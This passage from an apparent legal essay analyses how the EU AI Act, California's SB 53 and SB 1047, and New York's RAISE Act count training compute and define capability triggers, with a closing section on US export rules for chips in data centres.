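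**Merged and expanded models.** A developer can also make a new model by averaging the parameters of two existing ones. The Commission would add the training compute of the two, so merging two models of $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would count as $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, even though averaging takes hardly any computation. This rule is clear but may be over-inclusive, since scaling laws describe single training runs and give no reason to expect the merged model to perform like one trained with the combined amount. A developer can instead enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, and would adjust the count accordingly. The Commission counts the compute used to train the original model but makes no such adjustment.

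Pistillo and Villalobos go further and recommend considering the computation a model performs in use. That would address a gap in what thresholds measure, but it would make it harder for developers to foresee whether a rule applies to them, because they cannot know before training how long customers will have the model reason. If legislators want to regulate computation in use, a separate test would weaken the training threshold less than adding that computation to it would.

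The Commission's detailed guidelines do not bind providers. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The list of exclusions may change as technology does. The July 2025 text refers readers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of training compute, but the two definitions are in paragraph 118. The narrower one covers only compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. The broader, cumulative one applies when a provider assesses whether its model poses systemic risk.

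Providers first need the narrower definition to decide whether they have a general-purpose model at all. The Commission's indicative test is more than $10^{23}$ FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. It allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a developer has to judge whether its model fits that definition before the compute count matters.

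### When another company modifies the model

Some developers publish their models' parameters, and other companies adapt these open-weight models for their own products. The law has to specify which company's compute counts toward the threshold and which company has the duties.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the example model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model also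 takes on the systemic-risk duties. The fallback figures are good drafting because they let a company determine whether it has become a provider even when the original developer has disclosed nothing.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and another modifies it using $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ more. The total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but the original provider stayed under $10^{25}$ and the modifier used less than a third of the original amount, so neither would automatically owe the systemic-risk duties. The same gap exists for any original model between $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission describes its one-third test as indicative and can designate individual models, but it would be more predictable to add a second condition that makes the modifier responsible whenever its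 own work takes the total past the threshold.

SB 53 is less definite. Curl reads its counting clause as including the compute used to train an open-weight base model. In Curl's example, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service. Neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily find out, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. Leaving out the base model's compute would avoid this result but exempt companies that build highly capable products on other companies' models.

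As a compromise, Curl proposes counting everything but applying the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. Curl concedes that this is also ambiguous, because officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. Other proposals use numbers instead. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a company that spent more than 10 million dollars fine-tuning a covered model using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that fine-tuning should count towards the American threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this figure because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance improvement, of about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute, which is weak support for a legal boundary. A practical advantage of the SB 1047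 formula is that a company needs to measure only its own fine-tuning, provided it knows that the base model is covered.

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must update its report after a stranger modifies the model, possibly without the developer's knowledge. The legislature could answer this by adding the words "by the developer or on its behalf". The Commission similarly treats further work by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle and applies separate rules to other companies.

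### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The European threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the regulated party proves otherwise. A provider whose model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. This period can start before training. The AI Act's drafters reasoned that companies allocate computing power well in advance, so under the guidelines, providers should estimate the cumulative total before pre-training and notify the Commission if it will cross the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use.

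The developer in the example would therefore have to notify before the main run if it had already planned the synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If it decided on them halfway through, the two weeks would start when it knew that the total would exceed the threshold. The notification must explain how the provider made its estimate and give the amount of compute to two significant figures. For this model the rounded figure would be $1.0 \times 10^{25}$, which does not show that the total exceeds the threshold.

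When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. It will usually try to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Benchmark results or forecasts can help. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a capable model harmless, because it regards those measures as part of the provider's duties, not a reason for exemption.

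Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision. Waldron lists much the same procedural requirements. Timing matters more for a developer's planning, however. The procedure in the guidelines has no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

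It is therefore fairly clear when the presumption brings a developer into the regime, but much less certain whether the developer can rebut it. A cautious company will budget for the full duties as soon as its estimate approaches $10^{25}$ and won't count on a successful rebuttal. This makes the presumption more useful for planning than a pure standard, but it also makes the threshold more important in practice than its provisional status suggests.

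### One model under three laws

The 120-billion-parameter model is subject to the systemic-risk rules in the European Union but falls far below the thresholds in California and New York. These policies differ but don't conflict, since no state forbids what the Commission requires. The differences in counting matter more for a successor that uses ten times as much compute at every stage. Its European total of $1.016 \times 10^{26}$ is about ten times the European threshold, so the counting details don't affect whether the European rules apply. In the two states, pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come to $9.92 \times 10^{25}$, just under the $10^{26}$ threshold, and including the synthetic text would take the total over it.

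The developer may or may not have to count the compute used to generate the synthetic text, depending on how "shall include" is read. If the phrase introduces a complete list, the successor is exempt. If it sets a minimum, the developer must decide what else to count, and preparing the training data is an obvious candidate. Both readings are reasonable, so the rule is unclear, but the legislature could fix it by adding one sentence.

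The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act's presumption counts only floating-point operations. Nearly all current training uses floating-point arithmetic, so the difference hardly matters today, but the states' wording would better accommodate a change in hardware. All three laws can apply to a developer before it crosses the threshold. California and New York cover anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross it.

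If the successor did count as a frontier model, its developer would have to publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents in both states. If the developer's annual revenues exceeded 500 million dollars, it would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a developer can satisfy both rules by meeting the shorter deadline. These rules do not contradict one another, so they pass Fuller's test of consistency. The developer still bears the expense of keeping several counts and the risk of getting one wrong.

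New York's law moved closer to California's in 2026. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. The original Act treated developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The amended Act uses California's revenue test and counting clause.

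New York and California may come to interpret the same wording differently. New York's Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the Act, so that office could explain how to treat synthetic data. SB 53 allows California's Department of Technology only to make recommendations to the legislature, although Curl writes as if the department could update the definitions itself. A developer might therefore get an official answer about synthetic data in New York but still have to guess how California would treat it.

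In its review, the California Department of Technology must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether an outsider can verify it. These are the right criteria, and they closely match what Fuller's tests require of a threshold. Public consultation closed on 1 June 2026, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the European Commission's official page for its guidelines still carried the July 2025 version.

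Laws in more states may complicate matters. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. Federal politicians have tried to override such laws, which is known as pre-emption. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws the administration considers burdensome. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. The order does not itself override any state law. That would take an act of Congress or a successful court case.

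Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would also place a duty of care on AI companies. A single federal definition could prevent states from counting the same model's compute differently. Until Congress acts, a developer planning a run for 2027 has to prepare for state laws that might lose their force before the run is over. Under the House proposal, they might lose it for only three years.

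### Is a rough count good enough?

Some critics think these difficulties show that compute is the wrong thing to count. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP, so thresholds don't capture them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objected that a threshold encourages providers "to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them safer. If compute is also hard to define, a developer may be able to stay under the threshold by choosing how to count it as well as by changing the model's design.

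Heim and Koessler reply that compute is relatively hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a less capable and therefore less risky model, which is much of what the regulator wanted. But they make this claim for a given architecture and training algorithm, and distillation and model expansion are valuable precisely because they change the method. The reply works well against a developer that simply trains for a shorter time, but it does not address Hooker's main examples.

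Their more important reply is that a threshold is only a first filter, with evaluations to follow. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, likewise call compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommend capability evaluations as a complement. A filter can tolerate some errors if a later stage corrects them. The European Union can correct errors in both directions, since providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a capable model that used less compute. But crossing the EU threshold triggers the full systemic-risk duties at once, so a provider caught by mistake bears the cost of complying until the Commission accepts its rebuttal.

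Efforts to prevent gaming can make a definition less clear. The Commission's instruction to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities is hard to evade because it is open-ended, but this also means a developer can never be certain it has included everything. A closed list would be easier to follow but would miss techniques developed later. The Commission's combination of a broad principle with specific inclusions and exclusions is a sensible compromise, and California and New York would do well to adopt something similar.

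The need for conventions does not make FLOP unfit for legal use. The two states also rely on a company's annual revenue, which also depends on decisions about what to include and when. Accountants have published standards for those decisions, and independent auditors check the results. Heim and Koessler suggest that developers follow guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, when they measure compute. A common standard of this kind would make FLOP more like revenue as a legal measure, although regulators would still need someone other than the developer to check the count.

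## Capability triggers: when a standard guides and when it leaves developers guessing

Even with an exact count of training compute, a regulator would not know what a model can do. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds often propose a capability trigger instead.

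*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses another option, a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation guidance, for example, allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Risk is the closest measure of what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

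Koessler and colleagues would therefore keep compute as the first filter and make capability, which evaluators can test, the main trigger for extra safety measures. Risk estimates would help to set the capability threshold, but not determine it.

These recommendations are mainly for companies. A company that sets its own capability threshold knows what it meant and can ask its own staff to interpret it. A developer under a statutory threshold has neither advantage and may be uncertain for several reasons. The words may be vague. The law may compare the model with rivals that keep improving. Tests may give unreliable or incomplete results. The developer may also not know who will judge the model, or how. These problems need different remedies, because a clearer definition doesn't make test results more reliable.

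### Vague words

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what it could do. The definition covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological weapons.

Before training, a developer could only guess whether its model would meet this definition. After training, it could run tests, but it also had to consider what other people could easily add to the model, and built-in safeguards made no difference. If someone found a simple modification after release that the developer's testers had missed, the model would have met the definition all along.

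The order dealt with this by telling the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and by setting numerical thresholds in the meantime. Developers had to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The capability wording explained the rule's purpose, and developers could use the thresholds to plan. A vague phrase does little harm when it only states a purpose, and officials can use it as a guide when they revise the thresholds.

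SB 1047 at first relied much more heavily on capability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create weapons that caused mass casualties, or helping to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least 500 million dollars of damage, if such harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. The developer also had to allow for a margin of safety and for possible later modifications by outside experts. It certified its conclusion under penalty of perjury, and if it had excluded the possibility, it was spared many of the bill's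 other duties.

Developers would have had to swear to a model's limits before the model existed. The bill excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. It did not excuse reliance on an unreasonable conclusion, so the protection depended on another vague word, "unreasonable". The California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis records a later proposal to remove the exemption, and the legislature passed the bill without the exemption.

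The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used compute and cost to define which models it covered, and applied a capability test later. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", take reasonable care over safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. "Critical harm" meant much the same disasters as before, together with "other grave harms" of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

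A developer could have worked with this more easily. Before training, it would have known whether the bill applied, and it had to write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether it had followed it. After training, it could test the model by the methods in that protocol. After release, however, the Attorney General could sue, and a court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive":

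- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The developer could therefore be sure that it had followed its protocol, but not that the protocol was good enough. Comparison with other developers' protocols would have helped over time, although the published versions could omit trade secrets and there would have been only a few at first. California has since retreated from this approach. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), contains the phrase "due care" in its findings, but its main duties concern disclosure.

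### A comparison that moves

In the European Union, capability is the legal test and compute is only evidence of it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The test of "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with "the most advanced models", but the AI Act does not say how many models that includes. Specifying the number would help, but the level a model is compared with would still change. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level, and it expects the level to change as capabilities increase.

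Suppose a developer decides in January to build a model as good as the best one on the market, and releases it in October. By then the model may be unremarkable if rivals have moved ahead, or among the leaders if their projects have failed. To predict this before training, the developer would have to forecast its rivals' progress as well as its own, even though rivals keep their plans secret. After training, it can measure its own model and compare the results with published ones. Its assessment may change again after release, since the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* accepts that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

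The guidelines reduce this uncertainty for providers above the compute threshold. When such a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission considers which models are leading at the time of notification. A provider that notifies before training can therefore see which models its own will be compared with. But early notification also makes the argument harder to win, because a model due in October, for example, would be compared with those available in January.

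A provider below the threshold may be in a worse position. Under the guidelines, a model counts as posing systemic risk, and the duties begin, as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify. A developer that matched the leading models with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore owe the full duties without any clear event to warn it. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, labels the capability test the "compute threshold condition" and presents individual designation by the Commission as the route for models below the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, so it should say in the guidelines that a provider below the threshold owes nothing extra until the Commission designates its model.

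The March 2024 version of SB 1047 also used a comparison that changes over time. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and any others that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's author had agreed to remove the words "in 2024" from the definition. Better algorithms make each year's $10^{26}$-operation models more capable than the last, so the meaning of "similar performance" changes every year unless the law specifies a year. A date gives developers a fixed level to test against, although that level will eventually be too low.

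### What a test score can settle

A regulator could replace both the vague words and the moving comparison with a score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out a method for the European Commission's research service. They combined four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA-diamond for difficult science, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval for programming. They calculated how much weight each should have from the results of more than 30 models. With rounded weights, the score is

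$$S = 2.60K + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H - 5.25$$

where $K$, $G$, $M$ and $H$ are the fractions of correct answers on the four benchmarks, in that order. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0.99, which they used as an illustrative threshold.

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on the knowledge questions, 45 per cent on science, 52 per cent on mathematics and 88 per cent on programming. Its combined score is 0.98, just under the threshold. Two more correct answers among the 198 science questions would raise it to 1.01. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so this model's legal status could change from one test run to the next.

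Hobbhahn and colleagues would reduce this problem by averaging three runs on most of the benchmarks and fixing the test conditions. The model would reason step by step, with no worked examples in the prompt and a set level of randomness. Developers can raise scores by changing these conditions. Most of the best results on MMLU-Pro come from elaborate methods, such as giving the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. Scores also depend on the number of answer choices. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on the original MMLU, which offers four answers to each question, and 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which offers ten.

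Tests in which a model uses software tools to complete longer tasks cost more, so evaluators are tempted to use fewer of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of the 500 tasks in one programming benchmark. If the tasks are a random sample and the model succeeds at a proportion $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model completes half the tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 2.2 percentage points on a 500-task test and 7.1 on a 50-task test. A result of 50 per cent on the shorter test is therefore consistent with a true success rate of about 36 to 64 per cent on tasks of that kind.

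An official test can be predictable without being accurate. If the law specified those 50 tasks and the tools to use, a developer could run them and roughly predict the regulator's result, even though neither would learn much about the model's performance on other tasks. That would be enough for the developer to plan, but the regulator needs to know whether the model is dangerous. These benchmarks measure general ability, and a high score in mathematics does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. In a companion report, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) describe a tiered approach that reserves the more costly safety tests for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses.

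A low score may also mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. Further work on a model may take it past a capability threshold months after testing. Some developers might deliberately try to get a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's score override the developer's if it was substantially higher and the regulator had used the developer's stated methods. Limiting it to those methods protects honest developers, who could not foresee the outcome if the regulator were free to try anything. Hidden questions would also deter cheating, but a developer cannot run a test it has not seen, and the public cannot check a benchmark that a government has classified.

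Even a well-specified test gives developers limited help before training. A developer can forecast scores from smaller models, but Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting capability from scaling laws is still difficult. They also recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds and test procedures every six months, so a developer starting a nine-month project might not know which test its finished model would face. Compliance is easier for weak models, because the proposal would let a developer stop testing a model that scored below, for example, 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

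### Who decides?

When the Commission considers designating an individual model below the compute threshold, it has to apply a list of criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the statutory list, includes the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. It also includes benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

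A developer knows its model's parameter count and data before training and its benchmark results afterwards, but it learns how many customers it has only after release. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. That figure is clear, but the annex gives no weights for the criteria, so a developer could know every relevant fact and still be unable to predict the Commission's decision.

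The procedure partly makes up for this, because the duties that follow from such a designation begin only when the Commission informs the provider. By contrast, if a provider crossed the compute threshold and failed to notify the Commission, its duties date from the crossing and the Commission can fine it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires a designated provider to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and to offer new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Other developers would learn more from the list if the Commission briefly explained each designation.

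Under SB 1047, developers would have had to act before a court made the final decision, perhaps after a disaster, on what counted as reasonable care. Gifford (1971) explains in *Communication of Legal Standards, Policy Development, and Effective Conduct Regulation* that if a court adds content to a law by interpreting it, people who read the law earlier could have learned only part of what it came to mean. The ruling against the first developer to lose a case would have guided other developers, but it would have come too late for that developer to follow.

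### Reasonable speed

Drivers have long been subject to standards of this kind. In *State v. Schaeffer* (1917), the Ohio Supreme Court upheld a statute against driving faster than was reasonable or proper for the road and its traffic. Waldron (2011) uses the case in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* to answer the objection that standards give people too little guidance. Waldron thinks a standard guides drivers by directing them to look at the conditions and work out a suitable speed, and that it respects their capacity to reason as much as a rule does.

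Another objection is that vague laws make people too cautious. NYU JILP's *Waldron on Vagueness, the Rule of Law, and Torture* quotes the Ohio court's reply that the legislature had intended to deter "[t]he reckless, wanton speed maniac". A legislature might similarly want developers to hesitate before releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon, even if they sometimes held back a harmless one. This argument is good where the possible harm is grave, but much weaker when the uncertainty is about who must file a report, because an unnecessary filing makes nobody much safer.

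Waldron later argued in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016) that standards are likely to work when there is good reason to expect people to apply them the same way officials will. Drivers usually meet this condition because they use the same roads as the police officer and the judge, see every day how other people drive, and learn quickly from near misses. Developers and regulators have much less shared experience. When California debated SB 1047, there was no settled view of how much help with a biological weapon was too much, and no record of such disasters to check anyone's judgement against. A careful engineer and a careful official could look at the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether the risk was unreasonable.

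Waldron's defence therefore does not apply to a phrase such as "hazardous capability" when it first becomes law. It works better for duties that resemble older ones. For example, companies and courts already had experience of judging whether computer security was reasonable, and could have used that experience to apply SB 1047's duty to protect models from theft. Shared judgement about dangerous capabilities can also develop if developers publish their methods and officials publish their reasons. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator can talk to all of them, whereas the police cannot talk to every motorist.

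Even drivers benefit when a general standard comes with numbers. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island (1963) read the state's general duty to drive at a reasonable speed together with a provision that set speeds for particular situations, so that drivers would know what the legislature expected. A capability standard could similarly come with a published list of test results that the regulator would ordinarily treat as safe or unsafe.

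### When a rule is worth writing

For Kaplow, the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how often people will apply the law, because rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. If a rule costs $W$ more to write than a standard and saves $a$ each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper overall once people have applied it more than $W/a$ times.

A precise speed limit is easily worth the cost of developing it because millions of people drive every day. Suppose an official capability test costs $20 million more to develop than a phrase such as "hazardous capability", but saves $2 million in legal and technical work for each model. The test pays for itself after ten models. If regulators replace it every six months, ten models must need it in that time, which might not happen with so few frontier developers. In a fast-changing field, precise rules can therefore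 cost more than they save, even where everyone would like more certainty.

But other developers also need to be able to learn from how a standard is applied. Kaplow recognized that precedents can turn a standard into something close to a rule, because later parties rely on what the first case settled. Developers get that benefit only if the decision is public and the next model is similar enough to the last one. Confidential negotiations between a regulator and each developer would have the running costs of a standard without gradually making the law clearer.

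In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mainly with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is plausible for a company with billions of dollars and its own legal department, but not for a university or a small firm.

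Their proposal mostly concerns how developers should make models safe, so it is a weaker argument for being vague about which developers the law covers. A company that knows it must take reasonable safety measures can hire experts, consult the regulator and look at what others do, but a company that doesn't know whether the law applies to it may not know that it should start. The final version of SB 1047 used numbers to determine coverage and a standard to define much of the duty. This was better than the early version's attempt to predict hazardous capabilities before training.

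### Vagueness and fair notice in court

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague, because the Constitution guarantees due process. MTSU's *Vagueness* explains the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People need a reasonable opportunity to know what the law prohibits, and officials need explicit standards so that they do not enforce it arbitrarily. Where free speech is at stake, a vague law may also lead people to avoid speech that it allows. In a later case, the Court suggested that guidelines for enforcement were perhaps the most important part of the doctrine. Such guidelines would matter for a capability trigger, because an agency could otherwise use a phrase such as "hazardous capability" to pursue one company and ignore another with a similar model.

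Businesses receive less protection from vague laws than individuals charged with crimes. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court expected businesses to consult the law before they acted, and noted that they could often ask the authorities to clarify it. It also tolerated more vagueness where the penalties were civil. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which relied on civil enforcement against large companies, would probably have survived a vagueness challenge. But the Court's reasoning depends on the authorities being able to give a useful answer, and an agency cannot do that if it has not decided how much help with a virus is too much.

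A company may have a defence against a penalty even when the law is valid. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but set aside a $25,000 fine, because a company reading the rules in good faith could not have identified that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". This approach suits a new technology because a regulator can develop its interpretation through early cases without fining developers for failing to guess it. However, it does not help a developer that guessed cautiously and delayed a harmless product.

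European Union law has a comparable principle of legal certainty. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), the Court of Justice held that rules imposing charges must be clear and precise, so that people can know their obligations and act accordingly. The Court also considers who must follow a rule. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, it accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if a business needs professional advice to understand it, especially since businesses are used to proceeding with caution.

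A provider that trains a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP would struggle to claim that the AI Act gave it no warning. A provider whose model matched the leading ones with only $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would have a much better case. If the Commission fined it for neglecting the systemic-risk duties before the Commission had designated the model, it could reply that no lawyer could have told it how many models counted as the most advanced, or which tests would decide whether its model matched them.

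## Prospectivity: rules that reach projects already under way

A provider fined for neglecting a duty that no lawyer could have identified can complain about timing as well as vagueness, since it would learn what the law meant only after it had acted. Under Fuller's test of prospectivity, a law should apply to what people do after officials make it. This is easy to apply to a single act, such as lighting a stove, but harder to apply to a data centre or a training run, which may be half finished when officials make the rule.

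### Three ways to reach backwards

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 and now rents 1,000 of them to a customer whose parent company is in China. An American regulator that wants to stop the rental could treat what the company has already done in several ways.

A government could fine a company in 2027, under a rule made that year, for what the company did in 2025. By then the company could do nothing to avoid this retroactive penalty. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal penalties. The law in Fuller's example, which validated marriages that lacked a required stamp, was also retroactive, but it helped people who could not have complied, whereas a retroactive penalty harms people who did comply with the law as it stood.

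The regulator could instead leave rentals in 2025 unaffected and require a licence for any rental from 2027 onwards. The company can obey this rule by getting a licence or ending the rental, although it bought its chips and signed its contract assuming it would not need a licence. Nearly every new regulation of an existing industry changes the future consequences of past investment in this way. Fuller accepted that the law could never change if everyone who had relied on it could insist on keeping it. This kind of rule is therefore prospective, but it can still be unfair if it allows too little time or relief.

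The regulator could instead announce that a rule from several years earlier had required a licence for the rental all along. If the old rule plainly covered the rental, this is an ordinary accusation. But if the company had good reason to read the rule differently, perhaps because officials had done so too, the announcement has the effect of a retroactive penalty without anyone having to defend imposing one.

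Even a fully prospective rule can leave too little time to comply. King Rex's subjects knew in advance that they would have ten seconds to reach the throne. How long a company needs depends on what it has to do. It can hold back a shipment or fill in a form on the day a rule appears, but separating two data centres that share a network may take months. If it needs a licence, it cannot control how long the agency takes to issue one. To apply Fuller's test of possibility, a drafter has to compare the deadline with the slowest step the rule requires.

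### The American rule of November 2026

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, consider comments on it, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. Congress has exempted export controls from these requirements. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

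The central provision, the licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve Chinese and other restricted companies, applies anywhere in the world if the volume of computing power is "significant". That word would be hopelessly vague alone, but the rule fixes it at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. At the H100's speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the threshold in chips is

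$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758.3$$

so 758 chips fall below it and 759 exceed it. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers, but TPP does not count this shortcut. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer with 759 H100s would need more than a year to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP. The rule therefore reaches far below the clusters that train leading models, and many operators that have never thought of themselves as part of frontier AI will have to check their customers.

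The Malaysian company's 1,000 rented chips come to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If it had instead rented the customer 500 chips at one site and 300 at another, the sites would come to 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, and neither would exceed the threshold. But if the sites share work as "linked data centers", their TPP is added together, and the total of 12.7 million is over the threshold. An operator may have linked its sites years ago to keep its service running during a power cut, and that decision now affects whether its supplier needs a licence.

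An exporter needs a licence under this provision only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that the use is highly probable, and they allow officials to infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. This protects an honest exporter from events it could not foresee. If a buyer takes on a Chinese customer two years later, the earlier sale of the chips did not break the rule.

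The duty then passes to whoever has the chips. According to BIS, if a data centre later starts providing significant compute to the restricted companies, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer will need a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the holder took no part in the original export. Such a rule is prospective because it depends on a new decision by the operator. It is less predictable when the customer's status changes without any such decision. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 chips in January and accepts a takeover by a Chinese company in June, the rental would then fall within the class of services that BIS wants to license.

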